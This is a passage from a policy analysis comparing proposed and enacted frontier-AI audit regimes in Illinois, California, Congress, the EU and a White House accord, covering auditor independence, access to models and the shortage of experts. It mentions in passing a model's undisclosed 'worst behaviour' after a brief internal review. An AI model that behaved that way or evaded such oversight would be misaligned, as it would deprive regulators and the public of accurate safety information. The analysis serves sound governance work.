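| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |
| Standard | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
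| Power to stop a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, at the Commerce Secretary's decision |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a joint bill by Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who is not formally backing the revised version. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that the July version separated two jobs. A licensed verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, and an auditor would check whether the developer followed it. Illinois requires only the audit.

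The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would help with the systems regulators currently know least about. It would also let officials limit how quickly a company's models become more capable. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but worry about the delay, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, Anthropic released three versions of Fable in less than six months.

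Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the leaked text much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. If Hashim is right, the draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in June for a power to block unsafe models. A developer's general statements may therefore be a poor guide to what it will ask for in legal text.

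### The companies' promise to the White House

The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements with developers. When the administration announced an AI accord on September 29, the vice president praised its approach of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

On December 3, the White House met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, 2026). By January 31, each company will also have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance.

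The auditor's job is unclear. The White House's wording could mean that the auditor monitors the models, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists monitoring as the internal team's task and hiring an auditor as a separate commitment. Stan also notes that the promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The published commitments don't require the companies to give auditors access to their models or to publish the auditors' findings.

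The promise may still be useful, since it covers six large companies and starts a year before Illinois's audits. Its value will depend mostly on the companies' contracts with their auditors, and the companies could show they are serious by publishing the main terms.

### How the designs compare

| | Illinois | California SB 813 | EU code evaluators | EU AI Office | White House promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
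| Who chooses the evaluator | Developer | Developer, if it wants one | Developer | AI Office | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer, whatever the result | Not fixed by the state | Usually the developer | The public | Developer |
| What the evaluator examines | Compliance, mostly through records and controls | AI risks, using methods the verifier identifies | The model | Documents, the model or both | "Model safety", undefined |
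| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Whatever the developer agrees to | Enough to test the model | Documents, the model and its source code | Not stated |
| Who sees the result | State and public, with redactions | Verifiers report yearly to the state | AI Office, in the developer's Model Report | AI Office, which need not publish everything | Not stated |
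| What can follow a bad result | A lawsuit, if the company broke the law | Nothing automatic | Closer scrutiny by the AI Office | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or fines | No stated penalty |

The AI Office has the strongest powers on paper, but Illinois has the most dependable timetable because its audits take place every year, even if nobody suspects a problem. The annual schedule matters because an agency that investigates only when something looks wrong will tend to miss developers whose documents are falsely reassuring.

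### Checking one claim in Illinois and in Europe

Suppose a developer reports in a 2028 system card that a model scored 55 out of 100 on a set of tasks about biological weapons. The developer's framework sets the threshold at which a model could replace a scarce expert at 70, so the developer concludes that the risk is low.

In Illinois, the audit might go like this:

1. The auditor reads the framework to see which tests the company promised to run, what score counts as dangerous and who must approve a release.
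2. It compares the card with the company's unredacted records. If the records show a score of 72, or show that the company ran the test three times and published only the lowest score, the auditor has found a serious problem.
3. It reports any departure from the framework, and whether the card might be materially misleading.
4. The company publishes a redacted report, and the attorney general decides whether to sue.

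If the score really was 55 and the right people approved the release, the company would probably pass. The auditor might think that 70 is too high or that the test was too short, but the law requires the auditor to check only whether the company complied. The audit could also come months after the release.

An auditor could try to go further and ask to test the model itself. The law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and "all materials reasonably necessary" might include the model if the auditor can't judge such a statement without testing it. A developer could reply that the law mentions materials and documents, not models, and that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Nobody will know how much access auditors can get until the first audits in 2028.

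The AI Office would start with the company's Model Report, which includes random samples from each test. It could use Article 91 to ask for the complete records and the reasons for setting the threshold at 70. If the answers weren't enough, it could use Article 92 to have its own experts test a version that refuses fewer requests and has more time to reason. If that version scored 75, the company's threshold would no longer support its conclusion. The Office could then require stronger safeguards under Article 93 if the result raised a serious and well-supported concern about risk across the EU.

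Only the European procedure can show that the company's test was accurate but inadequate. It needs people who understand biological weapons and can get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model, and the Office may have too few of them to use it often. Illinois's procedure needs expertise that is easier to find, and it is well suited to finding a false number.

### An audit against the company's own rules

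An Illinois auditor could fairly easily catch several known failures. Illinois requires the report by the time of release, so an auditor would notice a late model card like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have also weakened their safety frameworks without mentioning it. An auditor who can read internal drafts could compare successive versions and check that the company explained every material change, as the law requires.

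The audit would be less useful for tests that a company ran but never mentioned. The auditor can ask for records but has to know or guess that they exist, because none of these measures clearly requires developers to register planned tests in advance. A yearly audit would also have come too late for Mythos Preview, whose worst behaviour appeared within weeks of Anthropic's 24-hour internal review. The auditor could confirm that the review took place and ask why it missed so much, but by then staff would have been using the model for months.

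The main problem is that the auditor uses the company's own definitions. Illinois requires a framework to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", but doesn't specify how high they should be. If a company raises a threshold, explains why and then stays below it, the auditor should report that it complied. The company may also have a reason to make fewer promises, because the auditor could find that it broke any promise it makes.

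There are at least three ways to deal with this. The government could write the standards, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) called this the minimum requirement for federal legislation and also asked for mandatory independent audits. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards, so it falls short of that minimum. The risk of government-written standards is that they soon go out of date, or that officials, having nothing else to work from, take them from developers' frameworks.

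Alternatively, outside experts could judge whether the company's own standards are adequate, as in the July FRONTIER Act. This is more flexible, but two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same framework, and a developer would then prefer the more lenient one. Under the third option, which Anthropic proposed, the evaluator would publish any disagreement with the company's risk report. Officials would then see a dispute that a simple finding of compliance hides, although publishing it wouldn't settle who is right.

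A January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes four levels of assurance so that buyers and regulators can compare the depth of audits. The levels range from a time-limited review to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The Illinois audit would probably be near the bottom of that scale. If audit reports stated their level, officials would be less likely to mistake a check of procedures for a finding that a model is safe.

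### Auditors who want to be hired again

Illinois bans payments that depend on the result of the audit, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired can still lose money by writing a harsh report, even if nobody threatens it or breaks the law. Suppose it charges $1 million for each yearly audit and expects to keep a client for four more years. If a harsh report creates a 50% chance that the developer will switch auditors, the report costs the auditor $2 million on average.

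This went badly at Industrial Bio-Test, whose head of rat studies came from its largest customer and later returned there. Illinois requires the audit report to list conflicts of interest among the people involved, which might reveal such a move if it happens before the audit but can't reveal a job offer that comes afterwards.

The best evidence on how to get outside auditors to report accurately comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for some factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were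 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

The experiment changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a safety framework is adequate. But the same approach would work for AI. Illinois could let developers keep paying for audits while a state agency picked the auditor from a qualified list, and California's register and verification bodies could become such a list. Developers could then no longer reward a friendly auditor, and the change would cost the state little.

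Congress has considered a weaker remedy. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the July FRONTIER Act, the act would have required Congress's auditors to report every year on whether AI auditors were still independent of the industry. The annual reports might reveal a general decline in standards, but they wouldn't change the incentives in any particular audit.

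Government evaluators, such as those in the SAFE AI Act, don't need to win repeat business, but they have political superiors, and the US testing centre has stopped publishing its results. They would need a legally protected right to publish, just as private evaluators need protection from their clients.

### Too few people to do the work

All of these measures rely on a small pool of experts. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors within four weeks. Companies that sign the EU code need outside evaluators, Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and the federal bills would add to the work. Developers also want to hire these experts and can usually pay them more.

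A writer from Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, says in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that "a few independent labs are chipping away" at the problem but are "nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". Fathom has promoted verification organisations for years and wants governments to use them, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how far the science falls short.

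When auditors are scarce, a law can lead to audits that involve little scrutiny. Illinois asks auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a familiar phrase in accounting, but AI safety has no equally settled standards. Large accounting firms could check approvals and records competently, and could hire a few specialists to meet the requirement for technical experience. But they would be less likely to notice that a test of hacking ability gave the model too little computing time.

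Strict independence rules can also make the shortage worse. Illinois bars an auditor from evaluating a developer if either has a financial interest in the other, and it is unclear whether free credits like those METR received from OpenAI would count. A rule that excludes every group with past ties to a developer might leave only people who have never worked with a frontier model. Lawmakers would exclude fewer people, and still remove much of the temptation to favor a client, if they instead required auditors to disclose their ties, limited how many years an auditor can serve the same client, and banned auditors from joining a client soon afterwards.

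The delay before Illinois's first audits therefore helps somewhat, because new firms have until 2028 to hire and train people, and the auditors hired for the White House promise will get practice before then. California's working groups are supposed to identify standards in the meantime. But a firm will hesitate to hire 50 specialists for a market that might not develop, particularly in California, where using a verifier is optional.

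### The case against mandates

Technology trade associations opposed SB 813 even though the bill wouldn't have made anyone liable just for missing its standards. Opponents of compulsory evaluation can make several reasonable objections.

Auditors charge fees, and preparing for audits takes up the time of engineers who could be fixing safety problems. Levi and colleagues warn of a growing patchwork of state laws, and a company might need separate evaluators for Illinois, the EU and the White House. Illinois reduces the overlap by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal law, but it has no similar provision for audits under California's or Europe's rules.

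The fees are a weak objection to auditing companies of this size. A $5 million audit would cost the smallest company covered by the audit rule 1% of its yearly revenue, and the leading developers a much smaller share. Duplication is a stronger objection, but it supports having governments accept one another's audits rather than requiring none.

Outside evaluation can create security risks. An evaluator may need to see attack methods, unreleased models and security arrangements, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Tests can also go wrong, as with the Hugging Face break-in and the British test of Mythos 5. A law that required many more of these tests by less experienced groups could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

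This is a serious objection to testing dangerous abilities, but it hardly applies to checking records. Governments could license only evaluators that can contain the models, and have them work on the developer's own secure computers. But the developer shouldn't have complete control over those conditions. Auditors who couldn't take notes, for example, would struggle with even a fraction of the material METR had to examine at OpenAI.

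A 30-day review before each release would have taken up more than a third of the time between the releases of Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. Delaying a new model can make people less safe if it has better safeguards or helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Delays could also help rivals in countries without such a rule.

This objection is strongest against the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. It doesn't apply to Illinois, where the audit doesn't delay releases. Evaluators could also start work before a model is finished, as FDA staff do with new drugs, and the SAFE AI Act's plan to place evaluators inside companies would make that easier. A regulator could skip the full review for small updates, provided the developer doesn't make the final decision about which updates are small.

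A company that passes an audit will advertise it, and busy officials may take "complied with its framework" to mean "safe". The audit could then discourage testing that would have found a problem. The most helpful rule, and one of the cheapest, would require the auditor to state in the company's published summary whether anyone outside the company tested the model and which of the company's claims nobody checked.
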